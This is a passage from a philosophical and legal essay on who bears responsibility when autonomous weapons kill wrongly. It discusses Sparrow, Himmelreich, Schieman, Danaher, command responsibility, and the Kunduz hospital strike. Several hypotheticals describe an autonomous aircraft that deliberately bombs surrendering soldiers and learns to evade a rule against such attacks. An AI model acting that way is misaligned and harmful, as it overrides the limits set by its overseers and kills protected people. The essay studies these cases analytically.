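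The last candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow holds that nobody can be morally responsible unless we can at least imagine punishing them. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would also have to matter morally. If we punished the robot for a bombing and later found that another aircraft had dropped the bombs, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so an army that sent it into battle would again be risking a soldier's life, which it had built robots to avoid.

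He explains the puzzle by comparing robots to child soldiers. Children make real choices, far more than any robot could in 2007, but they don't fully understand the morality of what they do, so it isn't appropriate to punish them. The adults who send them to fight don't control them. A child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child might still do something else.

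Sparrow places children, and perhaps future machines, between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. We attribute the effects of a thing with little or no autonomy, such as a shell, to whoever set it going, while full moral agents answer for themselves. Anything in between is too independent to count as someone's tool but not responsible enough to blame. He expects robots to become autonomous enough to enter this middle category, and finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

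The comparison makes it believable that such a band exists, but it doesn't show that the adults escape responsibility. Sparrow concedes in a footnote that he has oversimplified, because other people may be responsible for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts, or for helping it. Most of his critics' arguments require little more than this concession. The replies below are about whether someone's responsibility for the circumstances is enough, and none of them depends on blaming the machine.

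### The programmer

Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the programmer can answer for what the weapon does, because the programmer decides when and how it learns from experience and can predict its "non-local" behaviour. This term seems to mean how the weapon behaves in general, rather than on one occasion.

Sparrow's own example supports Swoboda. In another footnote, Sparrow explains how the aircraft could come to bomb surrendering men. Its makers might have given it objectives such as preserving their own side's strength, damaging enemy morale and gathering information about new bombs, and killing the men might score well on all of them. If so, somebody built a weapon with reasons to kill prisoners and no effective rule against it. The example excludes a targeting error and confused orders, but not badly chosen objectives. A designer who chose them would deserve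 blame, and a court could say so without a new theory of responsibility.

Better designers would be harder to blame. Suppose they gave the aircraft a strict rule against attacking anyone who surrenders, and it obeyed the rule in thousands of realistic tests. If it later learned to get around the rule, Swoboda's point about learning would apply. The designers could have stopped it from learning after the tests. By letting it continue, they sent out a machine that the tests no longer described, and they would need a very good reason for that. If they did stop the learning and the aircraft still failed in a situation unlike any in the tests, only Swoboda's point about general behaviour would still apply. The designers would then be like Simpson and Müller's engineers, who are to blame only if they failed to build to the required standard.

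### The commander

The fullest defence of the view that commanders are responsible comes from Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He defines a responsibility gap by three conditions. Something that can act but can't be morally responsible does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been. He then asks what it takes to control an outcome, and gives a demanding answer. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

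1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. She controls whether the compound is bombed, even though a machine does the bombing. Now suppose she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs one while out of contact. She doesn't control that bombing, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to a different target or to none. But she does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, that the weapon goes out and either bombs some target or bombs none.

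He sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control the particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Some philosophers reject the first claim because they accept a weaker definition of control. Others reject the second. They may, for instance, trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do with a driver who chose to get drunk and then lost control of the car. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds that the commander is responsible for taking the risk of such a bombing.

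He supports this with two examples. In the first, a killer has two victims at his mercy and runs a machine that kills one of them at random. He doesn't control which one dies, but he is plainly responsible. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing it is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may not be to blame, but people can ask her to explain the decision, and she may owe the ranger's family an apology.

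In Himmelreich's main version of the surrender case, a drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, which he calls an error of belief. In Sparrow's version, the aircraft knows the men have surrendered and bombs them anyway, which is an error of intent. Himmelreich thinks the same answer covers both, since the officer who launches the aircraft takes the risk of either error. She can also foresee that the weapon might attack people it shouldn't, because no soldier or machine is perfect.

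This answer shows only that the commander controls the launch, which Sparrow never denied. Whatever the aircraft does after take-off, it bombs some target or none, so controlling that outcome is the same as controlling the launch. Himmelreich also says that a gap exists if nobody is responsible for an act that a human would have been responsible for, and he denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. So by his own definition, there seems to be a gap for exactly the act that concerned Sparrow.

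He can reply that people who hold the officer responsible for the bombing mainly want to be able to question her and, if she was careless, blame her, and that his view allows both. This is a good reply if B1 requires only that someone be answerable. But the officer could explain to the dead soldiers' families only why she sent the aircraft, not why she killed men who were surrendering, because she hadn't decided to kill them.

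The officer doesn't automatically deserve blame either. The random killer deserves it because both of his possible outcomes are murders. Most of the possible results of the officer's order were lawful, so she is more like the head of the rescue team. Himmelreich accepts that blame depends on what evidence she had and whether she was negligent or reckless. He also leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk she took. This matters a great deal in the surrender case, because she might learn from a test report that the aircraft misidentifies one target in a hundred, but she is unlikely to find the possibility of revenge listed there.

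### The soldier's share

When a soldier commits a war crime, both the soldier and the commanders can be to blame. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman asks what happens to the soldier's part of the blame when a machine does the killing. He answers that such a machine is a sophisticated tool and that the people who delegate tasks to it bear all the responsibility.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private who deployed to Iraq in 2005. Green and three other soldiers planned the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had needed a "moral waiver" to enlist him because of his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis" on a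 form from the unit's stress team. Schieman compares Green to a weapon that is capable but morally blind. He argues that Green's superiors were at fault for keeping him in the field, and would have been even if Green had never killed the family.

This is a convincing case of superiors deserving blame, but it rests on the warnings they ignored, and the officer in Sparrow's case had none. The case also suggests that the soldier's share of the blame doesn't pass to his superiors. A court sentenced Green to life in prison for what he did, while his superiors were guilty of failing to stop him. If Green had been a machine, they would have been just as negligent, but it is hard to see why they would also have become guilty of the murders.

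When a machine replaces a soldier, the soldier's share of the guilt probably disappears. That share exists only when a person who could have known better chooses to do wrong. If the machine isn't such a person, nobody has made that choice, so there is no guilt left for anyone to bear and nobody has escaped justice. The victims' families still lose something, because they have no killer to confront.

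Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame commanders for a machine's choices. Schieman replies, "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. This doesn't help against strand B, which requires someone who can *fairly* answer. Filler (2026) offers a more useful comparison in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. If a ship's crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep, the navy relieves the captain of command. That can be fair, because she was responsible for building a crew that could be trusted without her. But removing someone from a post needs much less justification than sending them to prison.

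Schieman's practical advice is stronger than his reply about fairness. In the late 1970s the US Navy introduced Captor, an undersea mine that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Captor couldn't judge whether an attack was justified, so its commanders had to limit the risk by choosing where, when and how to use it. More sophisticated machines are harder to restrict because they may seem to understand more than they do. Schieman compares them to teenagers, whom the law allows to do less than adults, partly to protect everyone else. Armies should likewise let a machine do much less than it seems able to do. An officer would be ignoring this advice, and would deserve some blame, if they sent Sparrow's aircraft to a front where the enemy was close to collapse and no one could call the aircraft off.

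### Armies and companies

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that if an autonomous weapon works within a military hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for its actions. Such a hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each of them may do.

After the bombing, investigators might find that the designers had run too few tests with surrendering soldiers, that a general had approved too large a patrol area and that a minister had hurried the aircraft into service. Each would deserve part of the blame, even if no single mistake would have caused the bombing by itself. But if they had all acted reasonably, there would be no blame to share. Each could explain their own decision, and none would deserve punishment.

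A group might be at fault even then. Suppose the army reasonably assumed that the manufacturer had tested how the aircraft responds to surrender, while the manufacturer reasonably assumed that the army would do it. No individual was careless, but together the organisations failed to carry out an obvious test. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor (2021) assigns responsibility to such group agents, including those in the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and the companies that supply them.

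Some of these groups may be too loosely organised to count as agents. According to a reader's notes, Taylor's *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots* takes up the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's idea that we can hold a group responsible as if it were already an agent, but only if doing so will push it towards becoming one. Parents do something similar when they hold a young child responsible in order to teach responsibility. This may be a good way to make arms companies behave better, but it is justified by its future effects and doesn't show that the group deserved blame for the bombing.

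Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a fine affects a corporation only by hurting people with an interest in its money. If nobody in the company did wrong, the fine falls on employees and shareholders who don't deserve it. A company can still pay compensation, publish its test results and explain its decisions, so it is better suited to being answerable than to being punished.

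In a reply to a later paper by Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that in almost every case one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon, and for everything that follows from that decision. He thinks that attention to groups can distract from this. He is surely right about the deployment, but responsibility for everything that follows is more doubtful, since it would include harms that no reasonable person could have foreseen.

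### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accept that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly be blamed. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a president, a general or another senior person agrees beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machines do. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its prestige. The same person would also get the credit if the machines behaved well.

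The arrangement does not require the general to have caused the bombing, only to have agreed to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens compare this link to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists because people agreed on it. They admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but the general, unlike a scapegoat, gives free and informed consent. They also expect the rule to make leaders cautious. They argue that nobody should deploy the weapons if no one will sign, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would.

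This provides someone to punish after the surrendering soldiers die, but that person may not deserve it. Guilt can't be transferred by agreement the way a debt can, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan and has to repay it if the friend doesn't. If a mother offers to serve her son's sentence for murder, her consent may mean that she can't complain about going to prison, but it doesn't make her a murderer, and the victim's family might reasonably feel that the wrong person was in prison. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that only people who deserve punishment should receive it.

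The general might deserve blame for signing if she knew little about the aircraft or had reason to distrust it. But she would then deserve it for her recklessness, even if she hadn't signed anything. The agreement is more useful for making someone answerable. A general who has publicly accepted responsibility can't later tell the families to ask the manufacturer, and she has good reason to read the test reports before she signs.

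### The wish to punish

Psychology may partly explain why people want someone to punish. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that when something that seems to act causes harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. He cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when they lost something by doing so. In other studies, by Carlsmith and Darley, people based punishments on what offenders deserved rather than on what would deter others.

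As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or the people behind them. But Danaher thinks the robots will be unable to deserve punishment, and their makers often won't have done anything bad enough to deserve it, because retributive blame requires at least recklessness or gross negligence. He calls the result a retribution gap. Retribution requires a guilty person, so this gap is harder to fill than a gap in compensation. The law can make someone compensate victims without proof of fault, or the state can pay them from an insurance fund.

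Danaher writes about everyday robots and doesn't object to their use, but his account shows a danger for the officer in Sparrow's case. The soldiers' families would know that the weapon chose to kill surrendering men, and the officer who launched it would be the person most closely connected to the killings. A court under pressure from the families might punish her for that reason, even though a wish to punish, however strong, isn't evidence that anyone deserves it.

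In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. Some choices are tragic because the considerations on each side can't be properly reconciled, and the person who chooses may carry the burden for years. Handing the choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden, but only if we don't insist on finding someone to blame.

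Deciding how many civilian deaths to accept in order to destroy a missile battery is a tragic choice in this sense. Bombing the surrendering soldiers was not, because there was a clearly right thing to do. Filler thinks the danger is relief from that kind of decision. He warns that computer analysis and confidence scores can work as a "moral car wash", after which leaders see killing as something the system authorised rather than something they did. He doesn't conclude that commanders should avoid AI. A commander who refuses a weapon that would have spared civilians, in order to keep her own conscience clear, must answer for that too.

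The benefit Danaher describes goes to the people making the decisions, while the civilians near the battery bear the risk. Those civilians are worse off if commanders who feel less guilt also decide less carefully. The Future of Life Institute quotes Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, as saying that commanders feel less responsible for weapons that are more sophisticated and so less predictable.

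### Whether institutions create the gap

Filler goes further and argues that any gap in accountability results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. A commander who sets an autonomous weapon's limits delegates the execution of an attack but remains responsible for it. She exercises her judgment beforehand, when she decides what the weapon may attack and where. The weapon may record its decisions in more detail than a frightened soldier could remember, but she still has to answer for them. She also has a duty to foresee its effects, so it is wrong to use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave. A simpler weapon may then be the better choice.

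Filler and Sparrow nearly agree about weapons that nobody understands. Sparrow would not use them because nobody could answer for what they did. Filler would not use them either, and says that commanders who used them anyway would be to blame. They disagree about a weapon that has passed every reasonable test. Filler holds the commander responsible for such a weapon as long as it stays within the limits she set. The aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers presumably did not stay within them, so the question is again whether the commander should have foreseen the bombing.

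His claim is persuasive about many real failures, because an army can choose to skip tests, keep poor records or divide the work so that nobody sees the whole. Matthias has also moved towards focusing on institutions. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, along with rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". But a well-run institution can still be unlucky. Its only choice then was to use the weapon, and if that choice was reasonable, calling the result an institutional failure doesn't identify anything the institution did wrong.

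### Learned behaviour in current systems

How often that happens depends partly on how these systems learn. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) uses the legal scholar Neha Jain's distinction between strong and emergent autonomy. A robot with strong autonomy acts for reasons of its own, as Sparrow's aircraft does. A robot with emergent autonomy behaves unpredictably because its behaviour depends on what its sensors pick up and on the probabilistic methods it uses to learn and correct errors. Current systems clearly have emergent autonomy, and we don't need to settle what free will is to see that this makes them hard to predict.

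Much of what Matthias wrote in 2004 holds for current AI systems. Researchers can now read some of what a large neural network represents, but not enough to foresee everything it will do. General-purpose models also respond to new instructions and situations in ways their makers never listed, so nobody can check every case. Filler gives the example of a system that is trained to recognise hostile behaviour in cities and then treats ordinary life in the countryside as a threat.

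Many current systems, though, are in one respect easier to answer for than Matthias's elevators, because developers usually fix a model's learned connections before they release it. Soldiers can therefore receive the same model that the testers examined. Its behaviour can still vary with its surroundings, and some systems keep a memory or get frequent updates. But if a weapon keeps learning in the field, someone has normally decided to allow it, as Swoboda's argument requires.

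Learned behaviour therefore strengthens B3's claim that designers cannot predict particular attacks, but it gives less support to the conclusion that they are not responsible. A programmer in 2004 might have been surprised that a trained network did something strange, but no competent designer or officer could be surprised by that now. The remaining question is how precisely they must foresee the harm. In discussing recklessness, Danaher asks whether a commander must have recognised the specific danger or only a general one. If a general danger is enough, almost any officer could be reckless whenever a weapon goes wrong, since every weapon carries some risk. But if she must have recognised the specific danger, she escapes blame whenever the weapon fails in a sufficiently strange way.

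Soldiers surrender in most wars, and everyone who fields a weapon against them knows that some may try. Designers and officers can therefore foresee that a weapon might attack people who are surrendering, even if they can't foresee whether the cause will be a blurred image or something like revenge. They deserve blame if they never tested for it. If they tested thoroughly and had good reason to trust the results, they are answerable but not to blame, like the head of the rescue team.

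The remaining cases are harms so odd that no reasonable tester would have thought of them. Human soldiers sometimes cause such harms too, but one soldier's breakdown doesn't happen to every other soldier at once. Copies of a single model share its flaws, so an army that launched a thousand of them together might repeat the same crime in many places before anyone had reported the first.

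## What the law can punish

An officer can deserve blame for deaths in war without having committed a crime. Criminal courts can punish only what the law already forbids, and only when prosecutors prove every element of the offence, but moral criticism doesn't depend on either condition. Walzer observes that officers do not face legal charges for killing too many people unless they commit a massacre.

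His example is General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American forces in Normandy in July 1944. Bradley planned to break out of the beachhead by carpet bombing a strip three and a half miles wide and one and a half deep near St Lô. A reporter asked whether he would warn the French people living there. Bradley shook his head, because a warning would also have reached the Germans.

International law allowed this kind of bombing in close support of troops, and the rule of proportionality did not forbid it. Even if everyone in the strip had died, Walzer says, the loss would have seemed small compared with the value of a breakout that might signal the end of the war. But he thinks Bradley also had a moral duty to look for ways to spare the civilians. Bradley could perhaps have warned people along the whole front, which would have kept the exact place secret, or attacked through a less populated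 area, or used artillery, which was more accurate. Walzer doesn't claim to know which of these would have worked, but he argues that unless Bradley considered them, we can't say he was trying not to kill the civilians. Bombs fell outside the strip and killed or wounded several hundred American soldiers. Bradley did not say how many French civilians the bombs hit.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon near a village could fail in the same way. Even if the deaths she expects are within the legal limit, she could be to blame if she never asked whether a slower weapon would have spared the villagers.

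### A prohibited act and a guilty mind

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove both a prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, and a guilty mind. Even the act is uncertain when a machine selects the target, because the officer who launched the weapon may not count as having attacked the people it hit. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's view that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the commander's act.

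Under an older doctrine, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of it. Danaher imagines a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats the poisoning as hers. An officer who sent an autonomous weapon to kill prisoners would be guilty in the same way. But the doctrine applies only if the officer intended the killing or knew it would happen, so it doesn't cover her if the weapon kills someone she didn't expect it to kill.

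The International Criminal Court (ICC) can normally convict a person only if they acted with intent and knowledge, under the *Mental element* article of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, explained in Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* that commentators and one chamber of the court take this to mean near certainty. Recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is therefore not enough. The crimes of attacking civilians and hospitals also require that the attacker "intentionally directed" the attack at them.

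The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard. In the Blaškić case, its appeals judges held that a person can be guilty of ordering a crime if they gave an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it would lead to that crime. Adil Haque points out in Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* that the tribunal also repeatedly counted reckless attacks on civilians as war crimes under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Because those rulings came after the Rome Statute, Haque denies that the treaty narrowed the crime. Others want the narrower rule, including Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, who argued in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not count. Lawyers also disagree about what "intentionally" means. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital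 Attack a War Crime?* (2016), it generally means purpose or knowledge in common-law countries, while some lawyers trained in civil law give it a much wider meaning.

For an officer whose weapon attacks civilians, the two standards work out roughly as follows.

| Her state of mind | ICC | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| She launches the weapon in order to kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| She is nearly certain that it will attack them | Probably guilty | Guilty |
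| She knows of a substantial risk and ignores it | Not guilty | Guilty |
| She overlooks a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Suppose the officer knows that her weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in a hundred. If she launches it once, she is far from certain that it will do so, and one in a hundred may not be a substantial likelihood either. If she launches it 500 times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is over 99 percent, so a prosecutor could say that she knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. But any general who fights a long campaign is nearly certain that some of his soldiers will shoot civilians by mistake, and this doesn't make him a war criminal, because expecting mistakes is different from directing an attack at civilians. The ICC's standard leaves out the question that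 matters, which is whether the officer had good reason to accept the risk.

A court that did ask about recklessness would have to decide whose judgment of the risk counts. Danaher notes that commanders may see a risk as routine when civilians would call it substantial. Haque adds that on one view, an officer is reckless if she knowingly took an unreasonable risk, while on another she must also have been indifferent to whether the harm occurred. An officer who worried about the error rate but launched anyway, because she badly wanted to take a ridge, might be reckless only on the first view.

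When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects the law to rely less on direct intent and more on which risks a user could foresee and understand, and to focus on failures to supervise. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. People continued to hold pilots responsible for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. A court could likewise convict the officer nearest to a weapon for a fault that began in its training data.

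### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Under the Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* article, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one;
2. forces under her effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try;
3. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
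4. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it; and
5. the crime resulted from her failure to control them properly.

The words "should have known" mean that a court can convict a military commander for negligence, but negligence would not be enough to convict her if she had carried out the attack herself. The limits of her power therefore matter a great deal, and Walzer examines them through the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita.

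Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, when his troops murdered large numbers of civilians and prisoners. An American military commission tried him in 1945. Prosecutors accused him of failing to control his men, but produced no evidence that he had ordered the killings or known about any of them. He answered that the American invasion had wrecked his communications, and that in practice he commanded only the troops retreating with him through the mountains of northern Luzon, who had committed no atrocities. The commission sentenced him to death, the US Supreme Court declined to review the case, and the army executed him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy objected that the Americans had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and were now condemning him for losing it.

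The defence lawyers said that this was strict liability, which means guilt without fault. One can defend strict liability by its results, since officers who expect punishment for any massacre will try hard to prevent one. Walzer objects that we don't want commanders to do everything they can to prevent crimes, because they would have little time for anything else. He adds that even a person's best efforts sometimes fail, so punishing someone who made them treats him merely as an example to others. Walzer concludes that Yamashita should have gone free. He also criticises the judges for never saying what Yamashita ought to have done, because only a series of such rulings could show later commanders what the law required of them.

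Bradley may have deserved blame for something legal, whereas Yamashita was executed after the commission convicted him of something that was probably not his fault.

An officer whose weapon has flown beyond radio range also lacks control over it. But the Americans cut Yamashita off from his troops, whereas she may have chosen a weapon she knew she couldn't recall. Her failure would then be launching it. If the enemy jammed the link in a way nobody had expected, she would be more like Yamashita. A useful ruling would specify what she should have done before the launch, such as limiting the weapon's area or setting a time after which it had to return.

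### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility also requires a subordinate who commits a crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that if war crimes require wilful action, autonomous weapons can't at present commit them. An officer may therefore escape conviction whether the machine is classed as a weapon or a subordinate. If it is a weapon, prosecutors need to show that the officer using it intended or foresaw the harm. If it is a subordinate, she can't have failed to prevent its crime, because it has committed none. Bo notes that many people treat the commander's liability as a way to close the accountability gap, but the work she cites includes Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

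Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) calls these systems subordinates because people with command responsibilities deploy them and set their tasks. That reasonably describes an army, but it doesn't show that the machine committed a crime. Child soldiers provide a better argument. The ICC can't try anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the crime, yet a commander whose fourteen-year-old fighters murder prisoners should not escape on that account, so perhaps the subordinate need not be someone a court could punish. Unlike a fourteen-year-old, however, a machine probably can't intend to kill a prisoner. Judges should also be slow to stretch a criminal law against a defendant, so it would be better for states to write a new rule.

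The element of knowledge is also a problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that reading a weapon's test results does not mean a commander should have known what it would do, because a machine that acts very fast may give her no warning before the harm occurs.

Command responsibility works better between human beings. If a captain is about to launch a weapon he knows is unsafe and his general does nothing, prosecutors can charge the general with failing to stop him. However, the captain's act must itself be a crime, so at the ICC his recklessness would not be enough to convict either of them.

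### The hospital at Kunduz

People often contrast these difficulties with ordinary war, in which human beings choose the targets and a court can find the culprit. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). According to the official *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. They fired from about 2:08 until about 2:38 in the morning, even though MSF staff were telling American officials what was happening from about 2:19. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

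The hospital was on the military's list of places not to attack. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) found that at least 35 people had received the hospital's location before the attack. A headquarters emailed the information to the aircraft, but the email didn't arrive, and the headquarters didn't check that it had. The American commander on the ground, who couldn't see his intended target, declared nine people at the site hostile. The aircraft's crew had watched unarmed people there walking around and sitting in chairs but never told him.

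The investigators concluded that the ground commander didn't know about the hospital but should have. They also found that he "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by using his self-defence authority for an offensive strike. They called the attack a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist.

Commanders considered action against sixteen people, including a general. CENTCOM (2016) listed removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining among the measures they took. Burns (2016) reported in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* that nobody faced a court martial. The United States paid $3,000 to each injured person and $6,000 to each bereaved family, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Zabihullah Neyazi, a nurse who had lost an arm and an eye, told reporters he wanted a trial in Afghanistan in front of the victims'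 families.

CENTCOM accepted that some of its people had broken the law of armed conflict. It denied that this was a war crime, arguing that the term usually means an intentional act and that nobody had known the building was a hospital. The ground commander's deliberate breach of the rules of engagement doesn't change this, because he meant to attack a different building. Whiting thought the ICC would almost certainly decline to bring charges for the same reason.

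Haque replies that the crew had expressed doubts about their target and had time to resolve them. The aircraft had recently refuelled, and nobody was threatening the Afghan convoy it was supposed to protect. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the strike could be a reckless attack on civilians. American military law also allows murder charges for killing with wanton disregard for human life, and manslaughter charges for culpable negligence. The investigators didn't explain why neither charge applied, and Just Security's *US Government Concludes no “War Crimes” in Kunduz Strike* made a similar complaint about recklessness. Whiting is more cautious. He says prosecutors would have to consider what information each person had and how much time that person had to act, and then prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

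So the law probably didn't rule out a prosecution over Kunduz, but commanders decided against one. In Sparrow's case, by contrast, he thinks nobody could fairly stand trial. Investigators at Kunduz could also question the ground commander, and they judged his explanation inconsistent and implausible. With an autonomous weapon, they could have read its data but not questioned it. Still, although people made the decisions at every stage, the families received only a partly censored account and some money, and there was no trial.

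We can't tell from one attack how often this happens, but Bo agrees that criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are scarce. She is responding to Heller, who argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. If accountability means criminal punishment, Kunduz suggests that the existing gap is large. Bo rejects that gap as a benchmark. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how a strike can kill civilians while the analysts blame the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. If the strike relied on an autonomous weapon, they could all blame the software too.

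### Alternatives to criminal guilt

Philosophers who say someone must answer for a death may want an explanation, compensation, blame or punishment. Branches of law other than criminal law can provide some of these without requiring a guilty mind. States could also create a new crime.

| Route | Explanation | Compensation | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | If a tribunal hears the case | Yes, usually to another state | For the state | No |
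| War torts | Possibly | Yes | Not for lawful acts | No |
| Product liability | If evidence comes out in court | Yes, from the company | If it was negligent | No |
| Crime of reckless deployment | At the trial | Not by itself | For the risk taken | Yes |

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, and the Rome Statute's article on *Individual criminal responsibility* does not affect this responsibility. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reported that the UN's work on AI weapons reaffirms state responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that states in those talks also affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. Oxford Political Review finds a precedent in landmines. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. The commission held Eritrea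 liable because it had laid the mines, even though nobody was watching over them when they exploded. The same reasoning would apply to a state that launched an autonomous weapon. But the money goes to a government, which may not pass it on to the families.

In a later article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that international law gives civilians harmed in war no individual remedy. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order payment. Crootof proposes that states should have to pay for harm to civilians whether or not the attack was lawful. This would cover the deaths that Simpson and Müller regard as nobody's fault. It would not obviously help the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who were not civilians. Crootof's 2016 proposal would help them, because it made states liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons. Both proposals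 would give armies a financial reason to reduce errors, though a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

Families could also sue the manufacturer. Rethinking SLIC notes that negligence and strict liability claims don't require a guilty mind, as criminal law does. These claims fit a faulty sensor well but Sparrow's aircraft less well, because nothing in the aircraft was broken and the families would have to show that its design was defective. The company might answer that the army had used the aircraft in conditions it wasn't designed for, and the army might keep the evidence secret.

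None of these routes punishes anyone, so states might create an offence of reckless deployment. An officer would commit it by launching a weapon that had not passed the required tests, using it outside its approved conditions or ignoring reports of earlier failures. As with drunk driving, she would be guilty even if no one was hurt. Prosecutors would not have to prove that she foresaw a particular attack or that the machine's act was hers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and Gaeta has suggested that a serious failure to do so could also make individual reviewers criminally responsible.

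Danaher warns that if it becomes too easy to convict commanders, armies may avoid weapons that would have done some good. A precise list of duties would reduce that danger, because an officer could know before the launch that she had met them. But the offence would punish her for the risk she took, so the families of the surrendering soldiers might see her convicted of skipping a test when they wanted her convicted of the killings. If she had met all her duties, she would not be convicted.

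Blame can also come from outside the courts. Arthur Harris directed the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. Walzer regards the bombing as criminal once the danger of defeat had passed. Nobody prosecuted Harris, but the government denied him the peerage that other famous commanders received. Walzer thinks this went a small way towards reaffirming the rules of war. Denying him the peerage was also unfair, because Churchill had been ultimately responsible for the policy and distanced himself from it. An officer who launched an autonomous weapon could make the same complaint if she lost her reputation over a machine that ministers had bought and generals had approved.

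## What is owed to the person killed

When an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, the people who kill him might still owe him a decision made by a person, not a machine. If they do, strand A no longer needs Walzer's account of war as a human practice, because the duty would come from what people owe one another in general. Philosophers who defend this view usually begin with an essay Thomas Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War.

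### Hostility and its object

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) asks why some acts of war are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. He defends, with some qualifications, a strict form of deontological reasoning that he calls absolutism. An absolutist may pursue good results, but will not murder one innocent person even to prevent several other murders. Absolutism isn't pacifism, so the absolutist has to explain why soldiers may do horrible things to some people and not to others.

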